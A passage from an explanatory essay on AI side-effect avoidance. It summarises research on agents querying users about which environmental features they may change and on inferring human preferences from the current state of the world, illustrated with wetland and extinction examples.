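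Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated layouts with ten carpets each. It found a minimax-regret question in every case they could check by brute force. It outperformed a simpler method most clearly when the agent could ask about only a few of many relevant features. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) extends the approach to cases where the agent knows no safe plan at the start. The agent asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or shows that none exists.

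These methods let people make the choice, but only if the list includes the right features. The 2020 paper assumes that the robot has been given the features and that the user understands them. If the agent asks a farmer whether it may change the water level, the farmer may say yes without knowing about the rails. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the choice of features strongly limits which preferences a robot can learn, and uses human input to teach it missing features. This helps if somebody notices that rails are missing.

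The level of detail matters here too. If each future gull chick is a feature, every walk changes some of them, and the agent can't find a safe plan without asking about birds that don't exist yet. If the number of gulls is a locked feature, ordinary births and deaths could break the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest *revertible* features, which may change as long as they return to their initial values by the end. Making the number of gulls revertible would allow a temporary fall but not an extinction. They also suggest asking about only one box if all boxes are known to have the same status. This is risky for animals, because permission to kill one gull doesn't cover killing all of them.

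*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that the wording of preference surveys can affect the answers. "May I save the spotted owl?" might get a different answer from "May I shoot 450,000 barred owls?" It also matters who answers. Kaebnick and colleagues would give local people, and Indigenous peoples in particular, the main say in most decisions about releasing modified organisms. But they think complete extinction may give people elsewhere a stronger claim to take part, so whom to ask may depend on whether species are described by region or for the whole world.

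Agents also have to ask the user at the right times. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions of a language-model agent learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) combines learning from user feedback with changing the environment so that an agent does less damage. In the marsh, the change might be to fence off the nests before the agent starts work.

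### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

An agent might also learn what people want without asking them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

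Their algorithm considers every path by which a person, Alice, could have brought about the present state s₀. For each set of possible preferences θ, it adds up the probabilities of those paths:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{paths to }s_0}p(\text{path}\mid\theta)$$

It then selects the preferences that make the present state most probable, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand, and combines them with the robot's task reward.

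Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability in small grid worlds. With either method, the robot avoided breaking a vase and a toy train. In another grid, the train ran on batteries, and using one was irreversible. Relative reachability penalized using a battery, so the robot let the train stop when the task reward didn't include the train. With Shah and colleagues' method, the robot inferred from an already missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, and supplied another. Such inferences could help with desirable irreversible changes, including some extinctions. For example, people eradicated the screwworm from North America, which is good evidence that they didn't want it there.

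The method is much weaker for parts of nature that people didn't arrange. In one grid, the vase was far from Alice's path, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the intact vase, and broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it spared the vase, because on some of her possible paths she would have had to avoid it. Shah and colleagues also give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it there, but their actions didn't put it there, so a robot using the method wouldn't infer that they want it.

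Suppose people who didn't care about the marsh's rails would have had a 5% chance of draining it each year, while people who cared would never have drained it. If the marsh has survived for 50 years, its survival is 13 times as likely if people care. An agent that began with even odds would now be 93% sure that they do. But if nobody could have reached the marsh, it would have survived either way, and the agent would still be at 50%. The method therefore provides the least evidence of what people care about in places where they have had little influence.

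The method may be wrong about what people value where they have damaged nature. If Alice has picked only two apples in a long time, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples. Similarly, it could treat a century of logging as evidence that people don't value spotted owls, even if the loggers didn't know how their work would affect the owls. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are, so an observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

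The method also doesn't settle the objection about wild suffering. Shah and colleagues expect that the inferred preferences will usually favour keeping the world much as it is. If people have never treated infested deer in a remote forest because they had no way to help, the agent may conclude that they don't care about the deer's suffering.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to list every possible past. Its algorithm starts from the present state and uses neural networks to simulate backwards what people probably did. Given a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on one leg, the algorithm learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell.

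The larger method still needs a description of the world, and one state doesn't contain enough information to determine which features matter. Lindner and colleagues therefore learned the features separately, using the same kind of encoder that could overlook a rail in a picture of a marsh. For the earlier grid worlds, they used features chosen by hand because they didn't expect an encoder to pick out the right ones. They also point out that their model assumes a single person shaped the world, whereas in reality many people shape it at once and constrain one another. A marsh might survive because a conservation group stopped a farmer from draining it, and the method would treat the two as one person with one set of preferences.
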